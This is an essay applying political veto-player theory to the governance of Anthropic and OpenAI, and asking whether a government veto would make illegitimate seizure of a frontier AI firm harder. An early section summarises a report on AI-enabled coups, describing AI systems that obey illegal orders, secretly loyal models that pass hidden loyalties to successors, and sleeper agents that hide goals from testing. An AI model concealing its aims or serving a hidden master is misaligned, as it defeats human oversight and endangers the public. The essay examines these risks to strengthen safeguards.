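# Veto players and the combined private and public checks on frontier AI firms

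## Who can block decisions at a frontier AI firm

A frontier AI firm develops AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Two of the best known are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Formally, no single person has full control of either company. A board of directors supervises the chief executive, a trust or a foundation chooses some or all of the directors, shareholders vote on certain matters, and employees can refuse instructions. Governments also check the firms, through means ranging from statutes to informal threats.

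Suppose a firm has a board, a trust that appoints most of the directors, and staff who can refuse to cooperate. A legislature then passes a law that lets a public agency block some of the firm's most important decisions, such as releasing a new model or changing who appoints the board. This could make the firm harder to seize, because one more body stands in the way, but it might also make it easier, because someone could take over the agency. What they could do with it would depend on the powers the law gave it and on what the other bodies can still do without its agreement.

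An illegitimate seizure means gaining control of a frontier AI firm or its systems by breaking or evading the rules that bind its leaders or the state's officials, in order to hold power without accountability. An investor who lawfully buys up shares does not seize the firm in this sense, and neither does a regulator who issues a lawful order that a court can review, even if people might dislike the result. People already in charge can also seize a firm. For example, a chief executive who has run it lawfully could escape the control of the board that has the right to dismiss them.

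Capture means that a person gains control of a body meant to check them, through appointment, payment, threat or deception. A chief executive can capture a board by filling it with friends, and a president can do so by telling directors that they will be prosecuted unless they comply. Capturing a board is worthwhile because it keeps its formal powers, so a decision it approves looks to outsiders like any other board decision.

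Two groups of people might try to block a decision at a frontier AI firm. Insiders are founders, executives and others who hold power within the firm. Officials are people who hold government office, including the head of the executive branch. A government veto is a public body's power to block a specific decision of the firm through a statute, a share in the firm, a contract or an informal threat.

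### Why both insiders and officials are candidates

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, makes the case for worrying about both groups. It examines how a few people, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a state. Forethought starts from the premise that rulers have always needed soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. It argues that advanced AI could remove this dependence, and identifies three risk factors.

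The first is an AI workforce that is loyal to an institution's leaders. Forethought gives the example of an army that buys AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers during tension with a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but don't settle which takes priority when they conflict, so the robots would carry out some illegal orders. Similarly, managers at an AI firm might replace senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction, including unethical requests that a human engineer might have refused.

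The second is secret loyalty, where someone builds an AI system that appears to serve the law and the public while covertly advancing the interests of one person or a small group. A chief executive who had already replaced human staff with obedient AI systems could order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation could do the same to its successors, until some of them were running military equipment. Forethought points to existing "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. These show that concealment is possible, but not how reliably an army's testing before deployment would detect it, though Forethought expects detection to be very difficult if the firm is technically far ahead of the people overseeing it.

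The third is exclusive access to capabilities that would help with a coup, such as weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. Executives or officials could demand this access by citing security or productivity. They might then design weapons without employing anyone who could blow the whistle, or hack into robots and autonomous systems that the armed forces had already deployed. They might not need to control the whole military, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

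This analysis rests on argument and scenarios rather than observation. The three risk factors depend on AI systems far more capable than those that existed when Forethought published the report in April 2025, and the first two also require institutions such as armies and governments to deploy those systems. The reasoning does not depend on whether company insiders or government officials are more dangerous. Forethought names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. It considers project leaders the greatest risk for secret loyalties, because they control how developers train the models. Its main concern about openly loyal AI systems is the military, where a head of state can press for obedience. Insiders have technical access and officials have legal authority over the use of force, so each group has something the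 other would want and a reason to watch the other closely.

The report's recommendations face the same difficulty as a government veto. Forethought wants governments to increase their oversight of frontier AI projects, and it lists government oversight among the few safeguards that a powerful leader cannot remove alone. That is plausibly true of a chief executive, but a head of state who already directs the overseeing agency might be able to remove it. Forethought partly addresses this by recommending that both the executive and the legislature build the technical capacity for oversight, and that governments avoid concentrating AI development in a single project unless doing so is necessary to reduce other risks. These are reasons to want checks from outside the firm, but they do not show that any particular agency should hold a veto.

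### Anthropic after its listing

How much a new veto would add depends on who can already block a usurper. At Anthropic, that changed when the company listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, with a structure that separates power over the board from power over shareholder votes. Anthropic remains a public benefit corporation, whose directors are required by Delaware law to balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of people affected by the company, and a stated public purpose.

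The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the first of these powers. Anthropic describes it as an independent body of five trustees, with arrangements meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. The trustees can appoint and remove four of the seven directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The business ethicist Kingston notes that their appointees became a majority of the board only in April 2026, when they appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis.

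The trustees do not run the company. They cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. To remove him, they would have to persuade the four directors they elect to act, or replace those directors with others who would. This takes more steps than dismissing him directly, and an executive who learned of the plan could use the time to resist. But it also means that a person who captured the trust would not control the company immediately, because they would still need directors willing to give the orders.

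Anthropic's seven co-founders hold the second power through Founder LLC. It owns a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, two of those three seats go to Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is the company's president and chairs the board. Selling new shares cannot dilute the founders' majority, because the voting weight of the Class F share adjusts to stay at 50.1%.

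Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides how the LLC votes. Any four of the seven can therefore direct its 50.1% of the total vote, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. The chief executive cannot do so alone, and the Amodei siblings together would need two more founders. Each founder also owns ordinary shares that carry about 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven voted the same way with both the LLC's shares and their own, they would cast roughly 61% of the votes. However, founders can vote their own shares differently from Founder LLC, so a founder who lost the internal ballot could still oppose the result with a small personal stake.

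Libnanews' *Anthropic*, describing the final prospectus, explains that if no majority forms within Founder LLC, the LLC generally casts its 50.1% of the vote in the same proportions as the holders of ordinary Class A shares cast theirs, subject to a quorum. The seven members cannot tie if they all vote yes or no, so the rule would matter mainly if someone abstained or left the group. A founder gains little by splitting the group, because the other shareholders then decide the outcome.

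This founder control was a late addition. The first of the seven prospectus drafts that Anthropic filed had no founder share and left control with the trust, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). The founder share has no fixed expiry date. Its special status starts to lapse once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. A 450-day period then begins, and when it ends the company takes back the share without payment. Other events, including the dissolution of Founder LLC, can end the arrangement. If the trust's share outlasts the founders' share, the trustees keep their right to appoint most of the board, and ordinary shareholders decide the rest.

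Who can change the trust's powers depends on whether the company has listed. Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust arrangement, Fortune (2026) reported in June, when the company filed confidentially to go public. After the listing, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them, according to the newsletter writer thezvi's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Employees vote through Class E stock, which gives staff other than the co-founders a vote on certain special matters but no share of the profits. Each employee's voting power depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

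That is one reader's summary of a long legal document, but it fits with what others describe. Libnanews notes that the trust's share has its own conditions for amendment, without setting them out, and Stokel-Walker writes that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties. If thezvi is right, the founders would not always need the trustees' consent, and a group of insiders could get around the trust by winning over the workforce. That would be hard, since Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and many of them presumably joined because of its stated mission. But the employees who would have to object work for the insiders who would be asking for their support.

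It is less clear who decides on the release of a dangerous model. According to KSL, the board has a safety and risk committee made up of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Yet Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for executives to defer to the board on such questions. Release decisions, on which many people would most want a check, therefore appear to rest on practice, even though the power to choose directors is set out in detail.

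### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI, by contrast, has more explicit rules on releasing models, and a single body holds the power to choose its directors. In October 2025 the company turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26% of the business but can appoint and remove all of its directors, as recorded in a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general.

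An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but it cannot block a release by itself. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Separately, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

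The committee's power to halt a release limits an executive who wants to put a model on the market too early, but it does less against the kind of seizure that Forethought describes. A person who wants exclusive access to a powerful model does not need to release it, and may well prefer that nobody else has it. The committee could perhaps respond through its authority over safety procedures, but halting the release would leave the model where such a person wants it. A government veto over releases would have the same weakness.

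The foundation's strength as a check also depends on how separate it is from the business it controls. Many of its directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement offers stronger protection than earlier proposals, under which the non-profit would mainly have distributed grants, but she worried that the prospect of profit would sway directors who serve on both boards. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, is an exception and serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who became a foundation director in September 2026, attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer.

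OpenAI and Anthropic are more alike than their charters suggest, in that the most valuable body to capture at either firm is the one that appoints directors. Someone who captured OpenAI's foundation could replace the entire commercial board. Capturing Anthropic's trust would let a usurper replace four of the seven directors, which is a majority, but the founders would still hold most of the vote on shareholder matters and could elect three directors who opposed the usurper.

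### What employees can do without a vote

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives employees, as employees, a vote in electing directors. Anthropic's Class E shares give them a formal say on a limited set of questions, but staff at neither company can vote on ordinary decisions such as whether to train or release a model. They can influence those decisions informally by refusing to do the work, leaving, or reporting what they have seen to the board, the authorities or the press.

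These options matter because the companies need skilled people who are hard to replace and whom rivals want to hire. In May 2024 Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's safety work, resigned and said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as recounted in Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. He soon moved to Anthropic. Altman acknowledged the criticism and said the company had more to do. One departure can draw public attention and deprive a company of some expertise, but this one did not by itself block any decision.

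Staff are much stronger when they act together. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, employees joined Microsoft, the company's main investor, and several venture capitalists in pressing for his return, and he was back within a week. Two of the three outside directors who had voted to remove him resigned. It is hard to say how much the employees influenced this, since the investors also wanted him back and the staff themselves held valuable equity. But the board could not make the dismissal last, even though it had the legal right to dismiss him. Informal power of this kind can stop executives from abusing their position, but it can also protect them from the people responsible for removing them.

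Refusal is also less reliable than a formal veto. A board that must approve a decision can stop it by withholding approval, but if one engineer refuses an instruction, a manager can give the task to somebody else. Refusal only works when enough people join in, and they must first know what is going on. An insider planning a seizure would therefore have a strong reason to involve few people.

Staff have informal power because a firm's leaders depend on them, and Forethought expects advanced AI to remove that dependence. An executive who can hand research to obedient AI systems has fewer people to persuade and fewer potential witnesses. This is a realistic possibility for frontier firms, since thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as presenting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as the core of its business plan. The check that employees provide may therefore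 weaken around the time models become useful for taking power, which is one reason to consider giving a veto to a body outside the firm.

### Two possible effects of adding a government veto

The agency from the opening example might have to approve any change to the powers of a trust like Anthropic's. If every other actor must also agree, the agency becomes an additional veto player, an individual or body whose agreement is required to change the existing arrangement. Four founders who had won over the staff and were ready to overrule the trustees would then also have to persuade, deceive or corrupt an agency outside the company. This would make the seizure harder unless the agency was already on their side.

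Alternatively, one captured actor may be enough. Suppose the agency must approve every new model, and a head of state has put a loyal subordinate in charge of it. The subordinate tells the firm that approvals will stop until the head of state's staff receive private access to its most capable system. Nobody has to capture the trust, the founders or the board, because the firm only has to decide that granting access is better than a long delay. Insiders could use such an agency too. If the law also required the agency's consent to dismiss the chief executive, a chief executive with one ally there could stay in office against the wishes of every director.

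## What makes an actor a veto player

The agency in these examples adds a real obstacle only if the firm cannot act without its agreement and the agency wants something different from the bodies that already have to agree. Political scientists ask the same questions about parliaments, presidents and courts. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) gave them a common vocabulary. It defines a veto player as an individual or group whose agreement is required to change the status quo.

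Whether a body is a veto player depends on the decision, so one that can block some decisions may be unable to block others. In Greece, only the parliament has to approve a change to a law. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president must all agree, unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override the president's veto.

*Veto players in presidential regimes* (Pérez-Liñán and Rodríguez-Raga, 2009) reserves the term "veto player" for actors whose approval is necessary but not sufficient to change the status quo. It distinguishes them from decisive players, whose approval is sufficient but not necessary, and from "dictators", whose approval is both. A president who can legislate by decree is a decisive player.

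### A worked example

In a hypothetical firm, a scale from 0 to 10 measures how much discretion the chief executive has over the strongest models. At 0 they need someone else's approval for every use, and at 10 they can use or share the models as they please. The current rules set the status quo at 4. The board's ideal is 6 and a trust's is 7, and both must approve any change.

Tsebelis assumes that each actor prefers whichever option is closer to its own ideal point. The board would therefore accept anything between 4 and 8, since both are 2 away from its ideal point of 6. The trust would accept anything between 4 and 10. The winset is the set of alternatives that every veto player prefers to the status quo. Here it is the overlap of the two ranges, between 4 and 8. The larger the winset, the easier it is to change the status quo.

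Now suppose a law also gives a government agency a veto. If the agency's ideal point is 5, it accepts only changes between 4 and 6, and the winset shrinks to that range. If its ideal point is 2, it wants the chief executive to have less discretion while the board and the trust want more, so no change satisfies all three. If its ideal point is 8, it accepts anything up to the top of the scale, but the board already blocks everything above 8, so the agency's veto makes no difference. In that case the agency is an absorbed veto player, meaning that it accepts whatever the others accept.

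Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, shows that a veto player is absorbed under any status quo if its ideal point lies among those of the others, here between 6 and 7. The agency, at 8, is outside that range, so it is absorbed only for this decision. If the chief executive's discretion had risen to 9, the board and the trust would both accept a cut to anywhere above 5, but the agency would refuse to go below 7.

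A French president can refuse to sign government ordinances. This power changes little when he belongs to the parliamentary majority, because he wants roughly what the majority wants. President Mitterrand did refuse when he faced a right-wing majority, but the majority then introduced the same measures as ordinary bills in parliament, where he had no veto. So a veto over one procedure does little if the rules let others use a different procedure to get the same result.

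### What happens when someone captures the board

Suppose the chief executive fills the board with loyalists, which moves the board's ideal point from 6 to 10, while the trust's stays at 7. The table gives the range of changes that all the veto players would accept before and after the capture, depending on where the government agency stands.

| Agency's ideal point | Board at 6 | Captured board at 10 |
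|---|---|---|
| No agency veto | 4 to 8 | 4 to 10 |
| 2 | No change | No change |
| 5 | 4 to 6 | 4 to 6 |
| 6 | 4 to 8 | 4 to 8 |
| 8 | 4 to 8 | 4 to 10 |

Without an agency, the trust is the only independent check, and it blocks almost nothing. It would accept 9.9, which is slightly closer to its preferred 7 than the status quo of 4 is. A body that wants moderate change can be a weak check on extreme change if its only alternative is the status quo.

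Before the board was captured, the agency at 6 was absorbed because it wanted exactly what the board wanted. After the capture, only the agency keeps the chief executive's discretion below 8. A veto that seems redundant while everyone behaves well can therefore be a useful backup, provided that whoever captured the board has not also captured the agency.

If a usurper captures the agency but not the board, the winset goes back to between 4 and 8, as though the agency had never had a veto. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, the political scientist Steffen Ganghof (2003) summarises the general result that an additional veto player may make change harder but never makes it easier. This result covers an agency that can only accept or refuse the change in question, but not one that withholds approvals until the firm hands over a model.

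### Who makes the proposal, and how bodies vote

The winset contains every change that could pass, and whoever makes the proposal has a large say in which one does. If the chief executive wants 10 and can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer to the original board and trust, they will propose just under 8 and get it. If the board makes the offer, it will choose 6, and the trust would choose 7. With an agency at 5 added, the chief executive can get no more than just under 6, and the board and the trust would propose the same. Tsebelis (2002) concludes in *Veto Players* that, in general, control of the agenda matters less when the winset is small. He traces the contrast between proposing and vetoing back to the Roman historian Livy, who described the tribunes of the common people as weak because they could only protest by veto while others held executive power.

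A board is also a group of people, and its position depends on how they vote. If their positions lie on a single line, a board that decides by simple majority accepts whatever its middle member accepts. Suppose seven directors have ideal points at 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, so the middle director is at 6. If a chief executive replaces the director at 3 with a loyalist at 10, the middle moves to 7. If all seven had started at 6, replacing three with loyalists at 10 would have left the middle at 6, but replacing a fourth would have moved it to 10.

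Tsebelis calls the similarity of a body's members its cohesion. Under simple majority rule, a cohesive body accepts fewer changes because there are fewer ways to assemble a majority for them. The effect reverses when the rules require more than a simple majority. If five of the seven directors must agree, the divided board will accept only changes between 4 and 6, because it now needs the director at 5, while the united board will still accept anything up to 8.

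Absences can raise the threshold without anyone changing the rules. If a decision needs a majority of all members and a third of them are away, more than three-quarters of those present have to vote for it.

Voting rules can determine who is a veto player. Until 1987 the governments of the European Community normally decided by unanimity, so each was a veto player. The Single European Act then moved many decisions to a qualified majority, and Tsebelis credits the change with hundreds of new laws and the completion of the single market within five years.

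### Hard to change does not mean good

This analysis does not establish whether a given change would be an improvement. Tsebelis describes himself as agnostic on that, and notes that people will want many veto players if they like the status quo and few if they dislike it. Strong vetoes are welcome when civil rights are already established, but unwelcome when a small minority controls the state, as in South Africa under apartheid. Similarly, vetoes that keep a chief executive's discretion at 4 would also help keep it at 9 once it was there.

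His claim about difficulty also applies in only one direction. Several veto players with very different aims will make large changes difficult, but having only one veto player does not mean that change will happen, because that player may be content with things as they are.

Tsebelis expects deadlock in presidential systems to make military takeover more likely, because the system cannot resolve its problems legally. Scholars disagree about whether presidential systems are more prone to collapse than parliamentary ones, and companies differ from states. Still, an executive who cannot make a change within the rules has a stronger motive to bypass them. The theory describes people who accept a veto, and a usurper might not, so a veto also needs someone willing and able to enforce it.

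### Veto players at Anthropic and OpenAI

To count the veto players in a political system, Tsebelis first lists the institutions whose agreement the rules require. If a stable majority controls one of them, he replaces the institution with the members of that majority. Finally, he removes any veto players that are absorbed. For the two firms, this method produces a shorter list than one might expect from their charts of boards, trusts and committees.

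The clearest veto players at OpenAI are Altman, or whoever he designates, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, because each can stop a model release. The committee's consent is not strictly required, since a release goes ahead if the committee stays silent, so its power works as a veto only if it learns about the release in time. The Safety Advisory Group only advises, so it is not a veto player.

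No published rule appears to require Anthropic's board or its safety and risk committee to approve a release. Directors who objected to a release could threaten to dismiss the chief executive, but that is different from the release requiring their approval. Each company's board is a veto player on decisions that require its vote, including the dismissal of the chief executive.

Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation mainly appoint directors, who can then make decisions without needing the approval of either body. The trust in the worked example had its own veto, but Anthropic's real trust would move the board's ideal point by appointing directors. Because it chooses a majority of them, it could eventually move that point a long way. Until it replaces someone, though, the board can still go ahead with a decision the trustees dislike.

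Founder LLC can veto any matter that needs a majority of the general shareholder vote, because it holds 50.1% of that vote. Its approval is also sufficient when no other body has to agree, as in electing the three directors whom the trust does not choose.

A founder is not a veto player as long as different groups of four can form that majority. If the same four always voted together, each would become a veto player, because the group would need all four votes to win. Tsebelis draws this distinction between a parliament with shifting majorities and one with a fixed coalition.

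If thezvi reads the prospectus correctly, the employees who hold Class E stock are a collective veto player over any attempt by the founders to overrule the trust. The trustees are not veto players over their own powers, because the founders and employees together could overrule the trust without the trustees' agreement.

On most other matters, staff can refuse, resign or protest, which makes a decision harder to carry through but does not veto it. Altman's return in 2023 is a harder case, because his dismissal arguably needed the agreement of staff and investors in practice. Tsebelis leaves informal actors of this kind, such as influential ministers and army officers, out of his basic count because they exist in only some political systems.

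A right to be informed is weaker still. As an observer on OpenAI's commercial board, Christiano can ask questions and warn his colleagues on the foundation, but he cannot block a decision by objecting. Such a right can still make another body's veto effective, because the safety committee can hardly halt a release it has not heard about.

### Are the trustees and overlapping directors absorbed?

Anthropic's founders helped choose its first trustees, and many of OpenAI's foundation directors also sit on its commercial board. In either case, the second body might add no further check because its members want the same things as the first.

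Similarly, Tsebelis expects parties in power that appoint constitutional judges to choose people whose positions they know. The judges' ideal points therefore usually fall among those of the parties, and the court is absorbed. If the same applies to founders and trustees, the trust would rarely stop anything the founders had agreed on.

Ganghof replies that people who choose a judge may know which outcomes the judge values without knowing which policies the judge will support. German parties and constitutional judges both accept that the state should tax different kinds of income equally. But parties must also consider budgets, elections and economic efficiency, so they nearly always prefer unequal taxes. Judges need an answer they can defend in law, and the Constitutional Court became an important veto player on tax even though parties had appointed its members.

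The reply fits Anthropic's trustees fairly well. They may share the founders' hopes for AI, but they are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, while the founders have to worry about revenue, investors and rival firms. Even with the same ultimate aims, the two groups could easily disagree about whether to delay a profitable model. The founders' involvement in the first appointments is therefore reason to suspect absorption but far from proof of it. Better evidence would be a case in which the trustees used their appointments to block something the founders wanted. The trustees' choice of Narasimhan does not settle the matter, because the founders might have chosen him too.

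Overlapping directors are a more serious problem. Two bodies with exactly the same members have the same ideal points, so the second body's agreement adds nothing to the first's unless the directors behave differently in their two roles. A director might take the charity's purpose more seriously at a foundation meeting, but this depends on the director's conscience or on a court that could enforce the duty to serve that purpose.

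The size of the overlap matters too, because one independent member can make a body independent only if that member's vote is decisive. Kolter's absence from the commercial board is more important than a single seat would normally be because he chairs the committee that can halt releases. Whether the committee is absorbed depends on its other members' positions.

Bodies with the same formal veto can also differ in how much they constrain others, as Ganghof and Eppner (2016) argue in *Equilibrium Veto Players* from a sample of 21 advanced democracies between 1955 and 2015. Another version of the study, by Eppner and Ganghof under the same title, adds that politicians sometimes have an incentive to form governments that absorb a second chamber. When that incentive is strong, they also have a strong incentive to weaken or abolish the chamber. Founders who face an independent trust could have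 similar motives, so absorption is worth checking repeatedly as the people and rules change.

### Problems with identifying players and their preferences

Ganghof accepts that veto player theory has improved the study of political institutions, but he identifies three problems in applying it. Researchers have to decide who the real veto players are, find out what they want, and judge whether different kinds of veto player behave alike. If they settle these questions after seeing the result, they can explain almost anything. He cites a study of pension reform in which the British government made concessions although it seemed to face no other veto player. The researcher preserved the theory by splitting the government into several players.

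Preferences are especially hard to measure because researchers usually have to infer them from the behaviour they want to explain. Tsebelis tested his theory by comparing how many significant labour laws European governments passed with the ideological distance between their coalition parties. The most divided government passed about one law fewer than a single-party government. Ganghof points out that the result loses statistical significance without four exceptional governments, three of which had been in office for a very long time. He also objects that general left-right scores are a poor guide to what a party wants from a particular law. If the test had failed, researchers would probably have blamed the scores. He therefore suggests treating the theory as a coherent framework that needs further assumptions before anyone can test it.

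The same difficulty affects the worked example. Nobody has measured where a board or a trust stands on a ten-point scale of executive discretion, and directors' views may not fit on a single scale. The example therefore assumes ideal points of 6 and 7 and works out what follows, without evidence that any real board or trust has those preferences.

Ganghof also questions the assumption that veto players accept any improvement, however small. An opposition party might reject a slightly better policy because agreeing would help the government win the next election. A junior coalition partner might accept a slightly worse one to remain in office. He measures this willingness with a "sacrifice ratio", which is the largest distance from its ideal point that an actor will accept, divided by the distance from that point to the status quo.

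Tsebelis in effect sets the ratio at 1, which is why the board at 6 accepted changes up to 8. With a ratio of 0.5 it would accept changes only up to 7, and with a ratio of 1.5 it would accept changes up to 9, including some it liked less than the status quo. Directors who badly want to keep their seats could have a ratio above 1, and a chief executive would not need to change these directors' views on AI to get their votes.

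American legislation poses another challenge to the theory, which seems to predict fewer significant laws when different parties control the presidency and Congress than when one party controls both. The political scientist David Mayhew found that Congress passed about as many in either case. Tsebelis answers that a minority of senators can usually block a bill by filibuster, so significant laws need some support from both parties even when one party controls both branches. This answer is more convincing than splitting a government into factions after the fact, because the filibuster rule exists independently of the result. It also shows that an analyst who considers only the Senate's majority rule can miscount the veto players.

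### Why veto players often leave their power unused

Actors who hold vetoes may rarely use them. König and Junge (2009), in *Why Don't Veto Players Use Their Power?*, studied the Council of the European Union, where national governments vote on laws that the European Commission proposes. They combined estimates of what each government wanted with the voting records on 48 proposals. A model that treated each proposal separately predicted that governments would vote No about a quarter of the time, but they cast only 14 No votes out of 719, and all 48 proposals passed.

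One explanation is that the Commission avoids proposals it expects to fail. Where König and Junge had data, about two-thirds of the governments' positions favoured more European integration than the status quo, so the Commission seems to have chosen subjects on which most governments wanted to move in the same direction. This doesn't explain why some governments voted for proposals even though they preferred the status quo.

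König and Junge think vote trading accounts for many of these cases. A government may accept a law it dislikes in return for support on another it cares about more. They simulated packages of up to ten proposals from the same policy area or the same period, and found that linking just a few sharply increased the predicted support. Packages built from random preferences did not have this effect. The simulation shows that governments could have gained by trading votes, but not that they actually traded.

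Other researchers attribute the agreement to a norm of consensus, under which governments avoid voting against one another even when they disagree. König and Junge reply that governments with such a norm would have little reason to keep fighting over the Council's voting rules, as they have in several treaty negotiations. But the two accounts are compatible, since governments might follow the norm in everyday business and still care about the formal rules in case it breaks down.

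Vote trading is also a problem for the winset. Tsebelis leaves out cases in which a player accepts a worse outcome in exchange for a promise on another issue, because including them would make almost any outcome possible. In a firm, founders might offer trustees a stricter safety policy if the trustees agree to more executive discretion. The limit of 8 in the worked example would then no longer hold.

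An unused veto is therefore hard to interpret. If a trust or a safety committee has never blocked anything, its members may agree with the executives, or they may have traded their consent for something. The executives may also have dropped proposals they expected it to reject, in which case the veto worked without a recorded vote. To tell these apart, an outsider would need to see early drafts and know what the executives asked for before the formal decision.

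## Shared consent compared with separate powers to act

In the worked example, the government agency could only accept or refuse a change that the board and the trust also had to approve. This is shared consent, where one act needs the agreement of several bodies. A law can also let an agency act alone, for instance by ordering a firm to hand over a model. That could create a separate route, where someone could seize control through one body without the agreement of the others. People call both arrangements checks and balances because both spread power across more offices, but only under shared consent would a usurper have to win over all of them.

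### Madison on means and motives

James Madison addressed a version of this problem in *Federalist 47*, one of the essays that he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay wrote in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the proposed United States Constitution. Critics complained that the draft mixed the branches of government. Madison agreed that putting legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands amounts to tyranny, but he read Montesquieu, the French theorist the critics relied on, as objecting only when one branch holds the whole power of another. A president who can veto bills, for example, has a share in making laws but cannot make them alone.

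*Federalist 48* explains why Madison wanted the branches to have this share in each other's work. He thought written boundaries between them were only "parchment barriers". He argued that the legislatures in Virginia and Pennsylvania had taken over decisions that belonged to the courts and the executive, even though the state constitutions were supposed to prevent it.

Madison's remedy, in *Federalist 51* (1788), was to give the people who run each branch both the constitutional means to resist the others, such as a veto, and the "personal motives" to do so. He relied on ambition for the motive. If officeholders' own interests depend on the rights of their office, a president who wants to stay powerful will defend the presidency against Congress. Madison also wanted members of each branch to depend as little as possible on the other branches for their pay, because a judge whose salary the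 legislature controls is not really independent.

Either condition can fail while the other holds. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may badly want to stop a release, but they can only advise. The head of a licensing agency might have full legal power to refuse a president's request but no motive to do so, because the president can dismiss them. Anthropic's trustees are a less obvious case, because their financial independence removes one reason to give in to the founders but doesn't give them a selfish reason to resist. Madison expected selfish reasons to be more dependable than good intentions. The trustees would have to care about their reputations, the company's mission or the standing of the trust itself.

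Madison argued from history and a general view of human nature. He thought the main control on government was its dependence on the people, and that checks between branches were a supplement to it. This raises the question of how much these checks achieve where the people have no vote.

### How a requirement to agree restrains two bodies

Economists have since formalized part of Madison's argument. *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1997) describes a constitution as an incomplete contract. It cannot settle everything in advance, so officeholders have room to abuse their power. The model has voters and two sets of politicians, an executive and a legislature. The politicians want rents, meaning resources they divert to themselves or their own causes, for example through corruption or party financing. They choose policy while in office, and voters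 then use the results to decide whether to keep them.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the voters' problem. Suppose a single ruler could divert up to 100 a year and values each year's income at 80% of the previous year's. A ruler who takes everything gets 100 and loses the next election. One who takes 20 every year and stays in office gets income worth 20, 16, 12.8 and so on, which also adds up to 100. The voters therefore have to tolerate rents of about 20 a year. If they insisted on less, the ruler would do better by taking everything and losing office.

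Suppose the executive and the legislature can each draw on the same 100 without the other's agreement. If each takes about 16.7 a year, staying in office is worth about 83.3 to each, which is also what either could get by grabbing everything the other leaves. The voters now have to tolerate total rents of about 33 a year, compared with 20 under the single ruler, because either body can empty the fund and each needs enough rent to prefer staying in office.

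This is a version of the common pool problem. Von Hagen (2005), in *Political Economy of Fiscal Institutions*, traces the problem in public finance to the use of general tax money for policies that benefit narrower groups. Whoever decides on the spending gets most of the benefit and bears only part of the cost. Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1996), in their earlier paper *Separation of Powers and Accountability*, warn that separating powers can hurt voters if it creates a common pool. The effect of adding a second office therefore depends on whether it must agree to what the first one does or can draw on the pool separately.

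Persson and colleagues' solution is to give the two bodies conflicting interests and require both to agree on policy. Forteza and Pereyra (2017), in *The trade-off between governance and checks and balances*, borrow this idea for a simple procedure:

1. The executive sets the total amount of rents, up to some maximum.
2. The legislature divides that total between itself and the executive.

The legislature moves last, so it keeps all the rents. The executive foresees this and sets total rents at zero because it dislikes rents that go to the legislature. If the executive could decide both the total and the division, it would take the maximum for itself.

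The conflict of interest matters as much as the procedure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each body gains 1 from every unit it receives and loses 0.5 from every unit the other receives. If the executive allows 10 units of rents and the legislature keeps them all, the executive loses 5. If a binding deal split the 10 units equally, each would gain 2.5 overall, so both would prefer to steal. In a single round, the executive can't rely on the legislature's promise to share, because the legislature can break it when its turn comes. A long relationship or a third party who enforces the deal could make the promise credible.

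For this reason, Persson and colleagues say that parliamentary systems need appointment rules to prevent collusion. Overlapping directors, like those at OpenAI, create the same problem in a firm. Adding an agency would restrain insiders only if its head would lose, or at least not gain, from their success.

### When people vote to remove the checks

Shared consent blocks good changes as well as bad ones, and Forteza and Pereyra study when this leads voters to give up the requirement. In their model, the legislature always prefers the status quo, so no reform can pass while the legislature and the executive must both agree. The executive knows whether the country needs the reform, but the voters do not. They vote in a referendum on whether to keep the checks or give the executive special powers to decide both policy and rents.

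Suppose voters think the reform is needed with probability q, and they lose 1 if the wrong policy is in place. If they keep the checks, they expect to lose q, because the reform never happens. If they grant special powers to an executive who proposes reform, they expect to lose 1 − q, plus the loss from the rents the executive will take. They therefore prefer special powers when 2q − 1 is greater than the loss from rents. At q = 0.8 they would accept a loss from rents of up to 0.6, and at q = 0.5 they would accept none.

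An executive who is strongly biased towards reform, or values rents highly enough, will say that reform is needed whether or not it is. Voters who know this will ignore the announcement, but they may still grant the powers if their own estimate of q is high. If they do, the executive will carry out the reform and extract rents even when the reform is harmful.

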